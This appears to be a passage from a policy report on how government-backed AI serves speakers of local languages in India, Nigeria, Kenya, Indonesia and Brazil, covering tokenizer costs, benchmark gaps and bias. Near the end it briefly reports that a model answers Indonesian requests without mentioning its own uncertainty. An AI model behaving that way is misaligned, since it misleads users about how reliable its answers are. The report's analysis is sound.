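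The Government of Kenya proposes a maternal health chatbot in "local dialects", audio farming advice in local languages, and multilingual assistants for public services. The proposals do not specify which languages, so a developer who delivered only Swahili could arguably claim to have kept the promise. In Indonesia, the best-known domestic models, Sahabat-AI, launched in 2024 with Indonesian, Javanese and Sundanese, the three languages that people most often use at home.

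### Why these languages?

India's list is a product of politics. The constitution named 14 languages in 1950, and parliament has since added eight. Bodo was added after a 2003 peace settlement with Bodo militants, in which the government agreed to consider its inclusion favourably. The list includes Sanskrit, which had about 25,000 first-language speakers in the 2011 census, but leaves out Bhili, which had about 10 million. Using an existing legal list spares officials an argument about which languages AI should cover, but it makes coverage depend on past political decisions made for other reasons.

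*Evaluating the Diversity, Equity and Inclusion of NLP Technology* (Khanuja, Ruder and Talukdar, 2022) puts the share of Indians who speak the 22 scheduled languages at almost 97%. The remaining 3% or so is roughly 40 million people. The 97% also overstates coverage, because the census counts about 50 million Bhojpuri speakers as Hindi speakers. Bhojpuri would be among India's ten largest languages if the census counted it separately.

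Nigeria's choices follow size more closely. Hausa, Yoruba and Igbo are the three largest indigenous languages, and the constitution also allows the National Assembly to use them alongside English. Pidgin has tens of millions of speakers but no official status. Nobody knows exactly how many people speak each language, partly because the 2006 census did not ask about ethnicity. In Kenya, naming a language usually means naming an ethnic group, which may be one reason officials prefer to say "local languages". Indonesian nationalists faced a similar problem in 1928 and chose a form of Malay as the national language, partly because it was not the language of the Javanese, the largest group.

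The lists also depend on which languages have data available, which in turn depends on money. In *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021) found that the approximate economic output of a language's speakers predicted the number of research papers about it better than the number of speakers did. Papers that covered more languages did not get more citations, so researchers had little career incentive to add a language such as Kanuri. A government that simply picks the languages with enough data will repeat this bias.

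### First and second languages

Coverage figures depend heavily on who counts as a speaker. In India's 2011 census, Hindi had 528 million first-language speakers, or 692 million including second- and third-language speakers. English had about 260,000 first-language speakers and 129 million in all. Khanuja and colleagues use the larger totals, which count multilingual people more than once, so their table of 23 languages adds up to almost 1.6 billion speakers when India had 1.2 billion people.

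The gap between how many people speak a language at home and how many can speak it matters even more in Indonesia and Kenya. In Indonesia's 2010 census, about 43 million people mainly spoke Indonesian at home, 68 million Javanese and 32 million Sundanese, but more than 90% of people could speak Indonesian. Few Kenyans have Swahili as their first language, although most can use it. A model that works only in Indonesian or Swahili therefore reaches a large majority of the country's people.

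A model in the national language may not serve people who speak it as a second language well. Someone who can bargain at a market in Swahili may struggle to describe the symptoms of a difficult pregnancy in it. Second-language speakers range from fluent graduates to people who know a few hundred words, and a census usually records both as speakers. Counting only first-language speakers as served therefore overstates how many people the model fails, while counting all second-language speakers as served understates it.

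### Counting people or counting languages

Blasi and colleagues devised a measure that makes some of these choices explicit. They first score how useful a technology is in each language, by dividing its performance by the best possible performance. A score of 0 means useless and 1 means perfect. They then weight each language by its number of speakers, *n*, raised to a power, τ (the Greek letter tau):

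weight = *n*^τ ÷ (sum of *n*^τ over all languages)

overall score = sum over all languages of (weight × usefulness)

Dividing by the sum makes the weights add up to 1. If τ is 1, a language with ten times as many speakers gets ten times the weight, so every person counts equally. If τ is 0, every language gets the same weight, regardless of how many speakers it has. Values between 0 and 1 give larger languages more weight, but less than in proportion to their number of speakers.

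The example below uses first-language speakers from India's 2011 census. The usefulness scores are invented for illustration and do not describe any real model.

| Language | Speakers (millions) | Usefulness (invented) | Weight, τ = 1 | Weight, τ = 0.5 | Weight, τ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 528 | 0.90 | 0.871 | 0.652 | 0.25 |
| Tamil | 69 | 0.80 | 0.114 | 0.236 | 0.25 |
| Santali | 7.4 | 0.30 | 0.012 | 0.077 | 0.25 |
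| Bodo | 1.5 | 0.20 | 0.002 | 0.035 | 0.25 |
| **Overall score** | | | **0.88** | **0.81** | **0.55** |

With τ at 1, the sum is:

(0.871 × 0.90) + (0.114 × 0.80) + (0.012 × 0.30) + (0.002 × 0.20) ≈ 0.88

All four languages are on India's official list, so a minister could truthfully announce 100% coverage of these speakers and an average quality of 0.88, even though almost nine million of them would have a service that scores 0.3 or less. Ending the Bodo service altogether would lower that average by only 0.0005.

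The measure has weaknesses. The "best possible" performance is sometimes only the best reported so far. For translation, Blasi and colleagues used a score for Serbian and Croatian, languages so similar that few other pairs could reach the same score. They also assume that everyone who speaks a language understands its standard form and benefits equally. Their own data cast some doubt on this, since a question-answering system was about 10% less useful to coastal Swahili speakers in Tanzania than to Swahili speakers in Kenya. Hindi, which has 58 dialects by Khanuja and colleagues' count, surely has similar gaps.

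An average can't show inequality between languages, so Khanuja and colleagues also use the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is 0 when performance is equal across all languages and approaches 1 when a single language has all of the performance. For question answering in 23 languages used in India, they report 0.83, higher than the 0.61 to 0.68 they cite for global income inequality.

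That comparison is less alarming than it looks. Test data existed for only four of the 23 languages, and the other 19 counted as zero. Even if a model had done equally well in all four, the Gini coefficient would have been:

1 − (4 ÷ 23) ≈ 0.83

The figure therefore mostly reflects which languages had a test, and is weak evidence of how unequal the models were. Leaving a language untested is still a form of neglect, because a government can't improve a service that nobody measures.

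### Whom to serve first?

The choice of τ is an ethical one, and it can determine which projects get funded. Suppose the government in the example can afford to raise Hindi from 0.90 to 0.91 or Santali from 0.30 to 0.80, but not both.

| Gain in overall score | τ = 1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi project | 0.0087 | 0.0065 | 0.0025 |
| Santali project | 0.0061 | 0.0386 | 0.1250 |

If people count equally, the Hindi project is the better choice. Suppose that usefulness is the share of questions a model answers correctly and that each person asks one question. The Hindi project would then add 5.3 million correct answers and the Santali project 3.7 million. If the questions are about medicine, the government would need a good reason to give up the extra 1.6 million correct answers. Choosing the Hindi project may still seem perverse, because no Hindi speaker would notice the change.

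One such reason is that help matters more when it goes to people who are badly served, a view that philosophers call prioritarianism. A prioritarian counts each person once but gives more value to improvements for those who are worse served. This differs from setting τ to 0, which counts one Bodo speaker as much as 352 Hindi speakers and would do so even if Bodo had the best service in the country.

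How much extra weight to give the badly served is a matter of judgement. If we take the square root of each usefulness score before multiplying by the number of speakers, the Hindi project still scores slightly higher, by 2.8 to 2.6. If we use logarithms instead, which favour the badly served more strongly, the Santali project scores higher, by 7.3 to 5.8. So a government that says it will give priority to underserved groups also has to decide how large a benefit to everyone else it would give up for them.

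The best argument for a τ near 0 is that languages are worth preserving for their own sake, or for what they mean to their communities. Blasi and colleagues found that this setting gives priority to small languages such as Warlpiri, in Australia, and North Sami, in the Nordic countries. Setting τ to 1 favors large languages that are already well served, such as Mandarin, Hindi and Spanish. Values in between favor languages such as Amharic, Bengali and Yoruba, which have many speakers but poor technology.

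A Santali speaker who is fluent in Hindi can already use the Hindi service, so a government that cares only about service should worry mainly about Santali speakers who are not fluent in Hindi. Preserving Santali also depends on the fluent speakers, who have one more reason to use Hindi with their children if the Hindi chatbot is much better than the Santali one.

Officials often cite preservation to justify lists of languages that don't serve that purpose. ITWeb Africa describes Nigeria's model as a way to protect the country's indigenous languages, and Tijani says the project is about "identity". But Hausa, Yoruba and Igbo have tens of millions of speakers each and are in much less danger than most of Nigeria's other languages. Choosing them makes good sense as a way to serve many people quickly, but a serious preservation programme would start with languages that have few young speakers,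 and would probably spend more on recordings, dictionaries and teaching than on a chatbot.

The conflict between serving the most people and serving the worst served may be milder in practice than in the example, because the first few thousand training examples in a neglected language usually help more than the same number added to a large one. Khanuja and colleagues tested this by training models to recognise names in Indian languages, using a fixed number of labelled examples that were either all in Hindi or spread evenly over seven languages. The even spread gave a higher speaker-weighted score in three of four comparisons. With 5,000 examples, one model scored 78.2 with the even spread and 74.8 with Hindi alone. The models are now old and the seven languages were all fairly large, so this doesn't show that adding a small language such as Bodo would also raise the score. But it suggests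 that governments may serve fewer people well than they could if they put everything into the biggest language.

Since the five governments mostly promise better services, they should probably measure language coverage by the number of people served, give extra weight to those who are badly served now, and focus on those who can't manage in a second language. Language preservation should have a separate budget and its own goals, so that officials can't use one aim to excuse failure at the other.

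### People who cannot read

Even when a service covers someone's language, they may not be able to use it. A text chatbot in Hausa doesn't help a woman who can't read, and almost half of Nigerian women couldn't read in the 2018 survey. People who are literate in one language may not be in another. Many Nigerians learned to read in English at school, and Awarri's lead engineer, Sunday Afariogun, told TechCabal that many "can speak their languages and Pidgin fluently, but cannot write them."

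Text support also involves choosing a script. Some Hausa speakers read their language in Arabic letters and others in Latin ones. People write Santali in at least five scripts, including its own, Ol Chiki. A developer who supports only one script can list the language as covered and still exclude speakers who read it in another.

Voice services avoid these problems. Speech recognition software turns the caller's words into text, a language model writes an answer, and speech synthesis software reads it aloud, though some newer models handle sound directly. Afariogun gives the example of a farmer who asks in Hausa about planting maize and gets an answer "without English, and without needing to read".

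Voice input also adds errors. Suppose the speech recognition software transcribes 85% of questions correctly and the model answers 80% of those correctly. The caller then gets a correct answer 68% of the time (0.85 × 0.80), compared with 80% for someone who types. These numbers are again illustrative, but the loss is likely to be larger for accents and dialects with few recordings. A caller who can't read also can't check on the screen whether the software transcribed "fifteen" as "fifty", which matters if the question is about a dose of medicine.

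The voice proposals vary in how much they would let people do. Kenya's plan to turn farming information into audio would let farmers listen to it but not ask questions. Brazil's plan has R$2.5 million for software that transcribes remote medical consultations, which mainly saves doctors time. A telephone line that takes questions would do more for people without smartphones or data. Joshua Firima, co-founder of the company KrosAI, imagined farmers "calling a number for crop advice in Tiv", the language that dropped off Nigeria's list.

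Afariogun said that Awarri plans to reach people without smartphones or a stable connection, but that the first users will be smartphone owners, developers and start-ups, and "from there, it trickles down". This order makes sense for a small company with little computing power, but it means the people who most need voice tools will get them last. Voice tools don't help deaf people, who need sign languages. The Brazilian government lists a tool for Brazilian Sign Language among the country's existing AI projects, but the tool belongs to the computer company Lenovo.

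### Speakers as suppliers of data

Developers of these voice services need recordings from the people they hope to serve, so it matters what those people get in return and how much say they have. In *A Review of Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030* (2025), Muchiri argues that Kenya's government treats local communities only as "data generators, system validators and passive consumers". Muchiri sees these communities as creators and custodians of knowledge who should be able to adapt a health tool to their own language and purposes before they are expected to use it.

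Kenya's strategy lists "participation and co-creation" among its principles. The drafters held town halls in several regions, where people asked for indigenous knowledge in AI systems. Muchiri credits the government with consulting the public.

But the document's ranking of interested parties largely supports the criticism. It classes citizens as "customers", who have high interest and low influence and are to be "involved periodically". A separate group called "communities" includes the African Union, the National Assembly and the Law Society of Kenya, but no group of people who share a language. Developers, researchers and investors, by contrast, "must be involved". The online survey drew answers from only 17 of Kenya's 47 counties, mostly from academics, civil society and business.

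Muchiri also objects that the strategy deals with intellectual property but not with the customary rules by which communities govern shared knowledge. Intellectual property rights can work against speakers, and Muchiri mentions a compilation of African languages whose owner's exclusive rights restricted further research. Under communal control, though, a developer may not know who can represent several million Luo speakers, and a long negotiation could leave them without any tool.

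A more modest rule would avoid most of that difficulty. Before anyone records speech with public support, the government could require the developer to state which service the speakers will get in return and by when. Efik and Ibibio speakers in Nigeria would then at least know what to expect.

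## How well do current models serve speakers of these languages?

The best models now answer exam questions almost as well in Hindi, Indonesian, Swahili and Brazilian Portuguese as in English, and Yoruba is close behind. That was not true in 2025. But cheaper models still lag in African languages, and most small languages have no standard test. A model can also write good Yoruba but answer questions about Nigeria poorly.

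### How the gap arises

The problem starts with a shortage of training text. In FineWeb-2, a large collection of non-English web pages used to train models, Russian accounts for 13.3% of the documents and French for about 7%, while all African languages together account for less than 0.5% (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report*, 2026). Training reduces a model's average error across its text, so errors in African languages carry almost no weight.

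Fine-tuning adds a second problem. Developers need examples of questions with good answers, and few exist in Hausa, so the cheap solution is to translate English ones. The model then learns Hausa that reads like translated English and covers topics that English speakers ask about. For example, a translated answer about American health insurance teaches the model some Hausa without teaching it how a clinic in Kano works.

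A tokenizer is software that cuts text into tokens, using a fixed list of pieces that developers compile from the most common letter sequences in a sample of text. If the sample is mostly English, common English words get a token each, while a Yoruba word with tone marks may need several.

Developers need native speakers to compare models' answers. Where they have few, they tend to rely on automatic scores, which can mislead them. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (2026), human raters gave translations into Hausa 4.0 to 4.5 out of 5 and liked GPT-4o's best, but every automatic measure ranked Claude's first.

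### What extra tokens cost

Suppose a sentence takes three times as many tokens in some language as in English. Developers usually charge by the token and models write one token at a time, so the price and waiting time triple. A model can also take in only a limited number of tokens at once (its context window), so the longest text it can handle is a third as long. The prices and speeds below are round numbers for illustration.

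| | English | Language with three times the tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in one answer | 100 | 300 |
| Price of a million answers, at $10 per million tokens | $1,000 | $3,000 |
| Time to write one answer, at 50 tokens per second | 2 seconds | 6 seconds |
| Text that fits in a 128,000-token window, measured in English tokens | 128,000 | about 42,700 |

Yoruba is a real example. In *Inherited Weights*, Câmara (2026) counted the tokens in 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which has the same content in every language. (Câmara runs a Brazilian company that builds language models.) The table gives token counts relative to English for two OpenAI tokenizers. OpenAI still used the 2024 tokenizer for GPT-5.

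| Language | 2023 tokenizer (GPT-4) | 2024 tokenizer (GPT-4o) |
|---|---|---|
| Portuguese (Brazil) | 1.47 | 1.15 |
| Swahili | 1.98 | 1.42 |
| Indonesian | 1.92 | 1.47 |
| Hindi | 5.41 | 1.53 |
| Igbo | 2.70 | 1.75 |
| Guarani | 2.53 | 2.11 |
| Hausa | 2.96 | 2.15 |
| Yoruba | 4.63 | 3.14 |

Other studies give lower figures for Yoruba. *The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) reports 1.85 for the same OpenAI tokenizer, using different texts. Somide compares tokens per word, which probably understates how many tokens Yoruba needs to express the same content, because Yoruba tends to use many short words. The measure should overstate the tokens needed for languages with long words, such as Swahili, and Somide's figure for Swahili is slightly higher than Câmara's.

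The 2024 tokenizer made Hindi much cheaper to process but did little for some smaller Indian languages. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) compared 2,009 professionally translated sentences and found that Odia, the main language of a state with more than 40 million people, needs 5 times as many tokens as English. Santali in its own script needs 13.7 times as many as English, slightly more than with the 2023 tokenizer. The paper estimates that a customer-service chatbot with 100,000 conversations a month would cost 56,640 rupees on GPT-4o in English, 89,145 in Hindi and 283,601 in Odia.

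These figures assume that the whole conversation is in the user's language, and standing instructions in English would shrink the gap. The choice of model affects cost more than the choice of language. On one of DeepSeek's cheap models, the Odia chatbot would cost about 37,900 rupees, less than the English one on GPT-4o. According to Somide, a dollar cost about 900 naira in January 2024 and 1,360 in June 2026, which raised the naira cost of a Nigerian company's dollar-priced services by about half in every language.

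For large models, the loss of usable length is the least serious of the three effects, since a third of 128,000 tokens is still plenty for a question about maize. It matters much more for small models that run offline on cheap devices. *Efficiency Measured in English* (2026) calculates that TinyLlama's 2,048-token window can hold 1,528 words of English but only 91 of Kannada. Kannada words carry more meaning than English ones, so the real gap is somewhat smaller, but 91 words is still hardly enough for a question and an answer.

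Governments that want to run open-weight models on their own machines may face higher token counts. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026) found that Bengali needs 1.56 times as many tokens as English with GPT-4o's tokenizer, but about 4.5 times as many with those of two open-weight models, Qwen2.5 and Mistral. OpenAI's open-weight models use nearly the same tokenizer as GPT-4o, so open-weight models need not have higher counts. *M-GATE* (2026) found that the choice of tokenizer alone can change the number of tokens a given language needs by a factor of four to six, and that Google's tokenizer had the smallest penalties.

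Developers haven't fixed this partly because a tokenizer's token list has a limited size, so adding a piece of Odia means leaving out a piece of something else. Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026) tested this in *A Multi-Word Tokenizer for 204 Languages That Needs Fewer Tokens Than GPT-4o's*. They kept the list the same size but added training text for 44 languages in which their tokenizer did worse than GPT-4o's. It then beat GPT-4o's in 33 more languages but lost its lead in eight others, and its results for Indian languages got slightly worse.

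But the limit doesn't explain figures like 13.7. One of their tokenizers, with a list exactly as long as GPT-4o's, needed fewer tokens than GPT-4o's for English and for all 25 combinations of Indian language and script they tested, partly because it stores common phrases as single tokens. It did worse on German, Russian and Chinese. The researchers have not yet trained a model with it, and a tokenizer that uses fewer tokens doesn't necessarily produce a better model. Still, Santali's penalty seems to result mostly from developers' priorities.

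### Which gaps have closed?

The most current scores come from *Multilingual support* by Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. The scores are for Global-MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions translated from English into other languages. Each is a percentage of the same model's score in English. The 2025 figures come from Anthropic's earlier table, which used a different translation of the exam, so the comparison over time is rough.

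| Language | Opus 4.1 (large, 2025) | Fable 5.2 (large, 2026) | Haiku 4.5 (small, 2025) | Haiku 5.5 (small, 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese (Brazil) | 97.8 | 99.4 | 96.1 | 98.1 |
| Indonesian | 97.3 | 99.4 | 94.2 | 97.1 |
| Hindi | 96.8 | 99.4 | 92.4 | 96.6 |
| Bengali | 95.7 | 99.2 | 90.4 | 95.4 |
| Swahili | 89.8 | 99.2 | 78.3 | 94.0 |
| Yoruba | 80.3 | 98.5 | 52.7 | 87.0 |

The gap between English and these languages has almost disappeared in the best model, but the small model's gap matters more for public services, because a ministry that expects millions of questions will probably choose a cheap model. The small model's score in Yoruba is 87% of its score in English. If it answers 85% of questions correctly in English, it answers 74% correctly in Yoruba, so its errors rise from 15 in a hundred to 26. Anthropic also tested the models with the maximum reasoning time, which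 a cheap service would probably not allow.

Older results for African languages are mostly out of date. Azime and colleagues report that GPT-4.1 averaged 81% in English and 67% in 14 African languages across seven kinds of task, but OpenAI has since replaced that model several times. They also warn that most safety research has focused on English, so safeguards against harmful answers may be less reliable in languages with little data.

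Harder or more specialised tests have found larger gaps, although most of the models in them are also out of date:

- **Smaller Indian languages.** *IndicParam* (2025) contains more than 13,000 graduate-level questions in 11 languages with little data. Gemini 2.5 was the only model to average more than 45%. The questions come from university exams in linguistics and literature, so a low score doesn't show that a model would fail at everyday conversation.
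- **Images.** In *HinTel-AlignBench* (2025), models that answered questions about pictures scored 8.3 points lower in Hindi than in English, and 5.5 points lower in Telugu.
- **Farming, law and finance.** *BhashaBench V1* (2025) drew its questions from Indian government and professional exams. Models did better in English than in Hindi in every subject.
- **Medicine in Brazil.** *Beyond English benchmarks* (2026) gave four models real Brazilian case reports in both languages. English was ahead by 7.5 to 12.1 points at finding the diagnosis, but there was no clear gap in suggesting alternative diagnoses, tests or treatments. The models did better than average on diseases that are endemic to Brazil.

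The Brazilian result shows that the language gap can vary by task. The same models had a substantial gap in one medical task and roughly none in three others.

For most languages, nobody knows how large the gap is. Azime and colleagues count 57 of Africa's more than 2,000 languages in FLORES-200, the collection of translated sentences that many multilingual tests draw on. FLORES-200 doesn't include Turkana or Tiv.

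### Does the model lack the language or the knowledge?

A wrong answer in Yoruba may mean the model didn't understand the question, or it didn't know the answer in any language. These problems have different remedies, so it matters which is more common. Two studies from 2026 designed to separate these causes produced results that look contradictory.

For *NaijaFacts*, Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues (2026) had native speakers and statistics experts in Nigeria write 100 questions about the country's population and health statistics, such as its fertility rate. They asked eight models these questions in English, Pidgin, Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba, then asked equivalent questions about Britain and the United States in the same languages.

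The models averaged 49–50% on the British and American questions in English, but only 20% on the Nigerian ones. Switching the Nigerian questions from English to Yoruba lowered the average by another 9 points, so missing knowledge lowered scores more than the change of language did. Letting the models answer Yoruba questions in English hardly helped. Two of the eight models were small ones adapted for Nigerian or other African languages, which lowers the averages, but no model scored above 31% on Nigerian statistics in any language. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6 each scored 28% or 29% on the Nigerian questions in English, compared with 66–79% on the British and American sets.

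Afolabi and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 5 in English on all 54 African countries. It scored 96% on culture and 98% on politics, but 26% on statistics. They suggest the statistics score is low because training text is mainly prose, while the statistics are in tables inside PDF reports.

The study may exaggerate the problem. Of the 100 Nigerian answers, 81 come from a single 2024 survey whose final report came out in 2025, so the models may have had little chance to learn them. Afolabi and colleagues reply that the models did just as badly on the 2006 census, but only three of their questions draw on it. The study also tested what models remember, and a chatbot that can search the web or a government database might get most of these questions right. Nigeria could publish its statistics in a form that software can easily read, which would be much cheaper than training a new model.

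*The Masked Advantage* (Zhang, Fei and colleagues, 2026) reached a more hopeful conclusion. It tested 79 models in 13 languages on multiple-choice questions, some requiring no local knowledge and others about local culture, history, law or customs. Each question came in both English and the local language. Of the five countries, the study covers only India, through Hindi, Bengali and Telugu, so it provides no direct evidence about Swahili, Hausa, Indonesian or Brazilian Portuguese.

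The two sets of questions differ in difficulty, so Zhang and colleagues used a method from educational testing that estimates a model's ability and a question's difficulty on one scale:

probability of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

They then calculated how much ability a model gains or loses by switching from English to the local language. The loss on general questions measures weaker command of the language. If models lose less on local questions, or even gain, the difference suggests that local knowledge is easier to reach in the local language:

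knowledge gap = change on local questions − change on general questions

| Languages | Change on general questions | Change on local questions | Knowledge gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telugu, Nepali | −1.22 | −0.27 | +0.95 |
| Bengali, Greek | −0.95 | −0.26 | +0.70 |
| Hindi, Persian, Korean, Polish, Dutch | −0.76 | −0.07 | +0.68 |
| Arabic, Japanese, Chinese, French | −0.54 | +0.22 | +0.77 |

(The small discrepancies come from rounding.)

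In percentage terms, if a model has a 70% chance of answering a question correctly in English, switching to the local language for the Telugu and Nepali group lowers that chance to about 41% for a general question, but only to 64% for a local one. The model still does worse on local questions in the local language, but by much less than its weak command of the language would suggest. In the main comparison, the knowledge gap was positive in 98% of the combinations of model and language. Zhang and colleagues call this a "masked advantage" because weak command of the language hides it in ordinary scores. Leading models such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash have better command of these languages, and the advantage was usually visible in their scores. They answered most local questions better in the local language than in English.

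The use of translated questions may also explain part of this result. The general questions were originally in English and the local ones in the local language, so switching languages also meant switching between an original and a translation. Translations lose nuance, and models may have seen the original questions during training, since many come from public exams. Both effects would produce a positive knowledge gap even if local knowledge were equally easy to reach in either language. Native speakers checked the English translations and removed bad ones, which reduces the loss of nuance but not the effect of training exposure. A better test would include local questions that native speakers wrote independently in each language and kept off the internet.

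The two studies can be reconciled because they test different kinds of knowledge. Exam questions about festivals or history cover topics that people write about often, frequently in their own language, so a better command of Telugu can help a model use knowledge it already has. People rarely write about Nigeria's fertility rate to one decimal place, so a model has little knowledge of it that better Yoruba could bring out. Improving a model's Yoruba would probably help a user who asks about a local custom, but a user who asks for official figures needs a model that can look them up.

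### Accents and dialects

People who can't read depend on speech recognition, which developers usually measure by its word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words spoken

If a caller says 20 words and the software gets two wrong and drops one, the word error rate is 15%. A single rate for a whole language can hide large differences between groups of speakers. Suppose 80% of the test recordings are in a city accent, with an error rate of 10%, and 20% are in a rural dialect, with a rate of 40%. The average is 16%, which looks acceptable, but the software gets two in every five words wrong for rural callers.

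The best-known evidence of accuracy gaps between speakers of the same language comes from a 2020 American study by Koenecke and colleagues, which found that speech recognition from five large companies had an average error rate of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. In India, a 2024 test called Lahaja used Hindi recordings from 132 speakers in 83 districts. Systems did worse for speakers from the south and the north-east, where Hindi is usually a second language. Speech recognition has improved since both studies, so their numbers are out of date. But if a developer publishes only one error rate for Hindi, readers can't tell whether the gap between accents has closed.

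Nigeria's government was therefore sensible to treat Nigerian-accented English almost as a separate language. The same reasoning applies to regional varieties of Hausa and Swahili. Collecting a few hours of test recordings from each region would cost little compared with training a model.

### Bias between groups who share a language

A model can be equally fluent for two users and still treat them differently because of caste, religion, ethnicity or region. One common test, the Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ), uses questions that don't give enough information to answer them. An Indian version might describe a Dalit man and a Brahmin man outside a shop and ask which one stole something. The correct answer is that nobody can tell, and a model that keeps naming the Dalit man is biased.

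India's IT ministry includes BharatBBQ, a bias test, in its own set of evaluations. *Inspect India Evals* (2026) applied the set to five open-weight models, and the best two scored 80% on a composite "India Fairness Index". It is good that a government measures bias at all, but a composite score can't show how a model treats any particular caste. The models were also fairly small, and many Indians use ChatGPT or Gemini instead.

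ChatGPT's models show some evidence of caste bias. In October 2025 MIT Technology Review asked GPT-5 to complete 105 sentences with one of two castes, and it gave the stereotypical answer in about three-quarters of them. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5, and filling in blanks is an artificial task. Such bias would matter more if a model helped screen job applications, where an applicant's surname often reveals caste.

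For Indonesia, *IndoBias* (2026) tests models in Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese and Makasar. It checks whether they assign a higher probability to the stereotyped sentence in a pair, and also has them write about different local groups. Bias about ideology and religion was greater in the three local languages than in Indonesian. Adding local languages to the training text generally increased bias, and general web pages introduced more bias than edited text such as news and Wikipedia.

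Higher measured bias is a problem for governments that want broader language coverage, but it isn't a good reason to leave Javanese out. A model that barely understands a language can't reproduce its stereotypes, so measured bias may rise somewhat simply because the model has become more competent. It is more practical to choose the training text carefully and test for bias in every language a service offers.

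### What the scores miss

One weakness of translated questions is that a model can do well on Global-MMLU in Yoruba with the knowledge of an American student. Such questions may also be vulnerable to leaks, because the original English exam has been public since 2020 and copies of the questions and answers have spread across the web. A model that has memorised an answer in English needs only enough Yoruba to recognise the question. Memorised answers may therefore account for some of the 98.5% in the table above, although nobody outside the company can say how much.

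Local tests can give different results from global ones. *MTEB-BR* (2026) tested embedding models, which convert text into numbers so that software can search it by meaning, on text originally written in Brazilian Portuguese. Models' ranks on this test correlated only moderately (0.75) with their ranks on the global multilingual leaderboard, and the model ranked third globally came 49th. A Brazilian ministry that chose its search software from the global leaderboard could get poor results.

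India has many local tests, but *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) finds that each developer reports results on a different selection, so buyers can't easily compare models. The government could fix this cheaply by requiring any developer that uses subsidised chips to report results on the same tests.

Most of these tests also use formal writing, while many Indians type Hindi in Latin letters and mix it with English. Arimbur and colleagues found that GPT-4o needs only 1.28 times as many tokens for this mixed text as for English, fewer than for formal Hindi, but token counts don't measure how well the model understands the text. Multiple-choice questions also differ from real use, because users don't give a model four answers to choose from. *BLUEX v2* (2026) therefore uses open-ended questions from Brazilian university entrance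 exams.

Accuracy scores also don't measure differences in manner. *One Model, Many Personalities* (hilaryan, 2026), a newsletter article about research that Anthropic published in July 2026, reports that Claude tends to challenge the user's assumptions in English, is warm and reassuring in Hindi, and carries out requests in Indonesian without mentioning its own uncertainty. If two models had the same error rate in Indonesian, the one that expressed uncertainty would be much safer for someone asking about a medicine. Only field trials can show whether people act on the answers and end up better off.

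## Do state-backed models behave differently from foreign ones?

State-backed models behave differently from foreign ones, but rarely in the ways their sponsors hoped. India's Sarvam 105B is good at some kinds of translation, but Google's free Gemma 4 answers more questions about India correctly. Nigeria's N-ATLaS is an American model with a little extra training, and it still struggles with Yoruba. Indian-built speech recognition has a better record, especially in languages with fewer speakers. Usage figures are scarce, but far more people seem to use ChatGPT than any of these models.

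### The models and their makers

| Model | Starting point | Parameters | Training text | Languages besides English | Public support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam 105B (India) | From scratch | 106 billion, about 10 billion active | 12 trillion tokens | 10 Indian languages | Subsidised chips |
| Sarvam 30B (India) | From scratch | 32 billion, about 2.4 billion active | 16 trillion tokens | 10 Indian languages | Subsidised chips |
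| Param2 (India) | From scratch | 17 billion | 2.6 trillion tokens in Indian languages, plus other text | 22 Indian languages | Roughly half the mission's budget for models |
| N-ATLaS (Nigeria) | Llama-3 8B | 8 billion | 0.39 billion tokens | Hausa, Igbo, Yoruba | Federal government initiative |
| Sahabat-AI (Indonesia) | Gemma 2 and Llama 3 | 8–9 billion at launch, later 70 billion | About 50 billion tokens for the launch versions | Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese at launch | Mostly private, with official endorsement |

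The three Indian models use a "mixture of experts" design, in which the model uses only some of its parameters for each token. The number of these "active" parameters largely determines how much computing an answer takes.

Sarvam launched its two models at the Delhi AI summit in February 2026. According to Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B*, both were trained entirely in India on computing power from the IndiaAI Mission. Business Today's *Sarvam AI launches 30B and 105B open-source models* (2026) quotes Sarvam's chief executive, Pratyush Kumar, as saying that everything was "from scratch, with no data dependency". The claim of "no data dependency" is an exaggeration, because Sarvam took many of its fine-tuning questions from open datasets, though it produced the answers itself.

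BharatGen, the consortium behind Param2, reports 2.6 trillion tokens of human-written text in Indian languages, according to *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (NVIDIA and AI4Bharat, 2026). AI4Bharat is a research lab in Chennai that Kumar co-founded. BharatGen's reported total is about ten times the size of Sangraha, a large public collection, although the two counts use different tokenizers. BharatGen has not released the text, so outsiders can't check what is in it.

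Nigeria's model is much more modest. Awarri Technologies' *N-ATLaS-LLM* describes fine-tuning Meta's Llama-3 8B on about 318,000 examples in English and 200,000 each in Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba. Awarri gathered open examples and translated them, including into Hausa, with American software (Google Translate and OpenAI's models). It also generated examples from Nigerian news sites and had people check samples of the translations.

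Indosat, a mobile operator, and GoTo, which runs ride-hailing and payment apps, lead Sahabat-AI. They built it on SEA-LION, a Singaporean project that had already adapted Google's and Meta's models to South-East Asian languages. Sahabat-AI is therefore only loosely "sovereign", but it gave Javanese and Sundanese speakers a model deliberately trained for them.

Brazil's SoberanIA began with the state government of Piauí, in the north-east, rather than with the ministry that leads the national plan. It aims to build models in Brazilian Portuguese for public services. Its backers appear to have published much less about their models' size, data and test scores than Sarvam has, so there is little basis for comparing them with ChatGPT. SoberanIA faces strong competition because the best foreign models already do almost as well in Brazilian Portuguese as in English.

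Kenya does not appear to have a state-backed model. The nearest equivalent is UlizaLlama, a Swahili version of Meta's Llama. Jacaranda Health, a non-profit in Nairobi, released it in 2023 to help answer questions from pregnant women and new mothers.

### What changes when a developer starts from scratch

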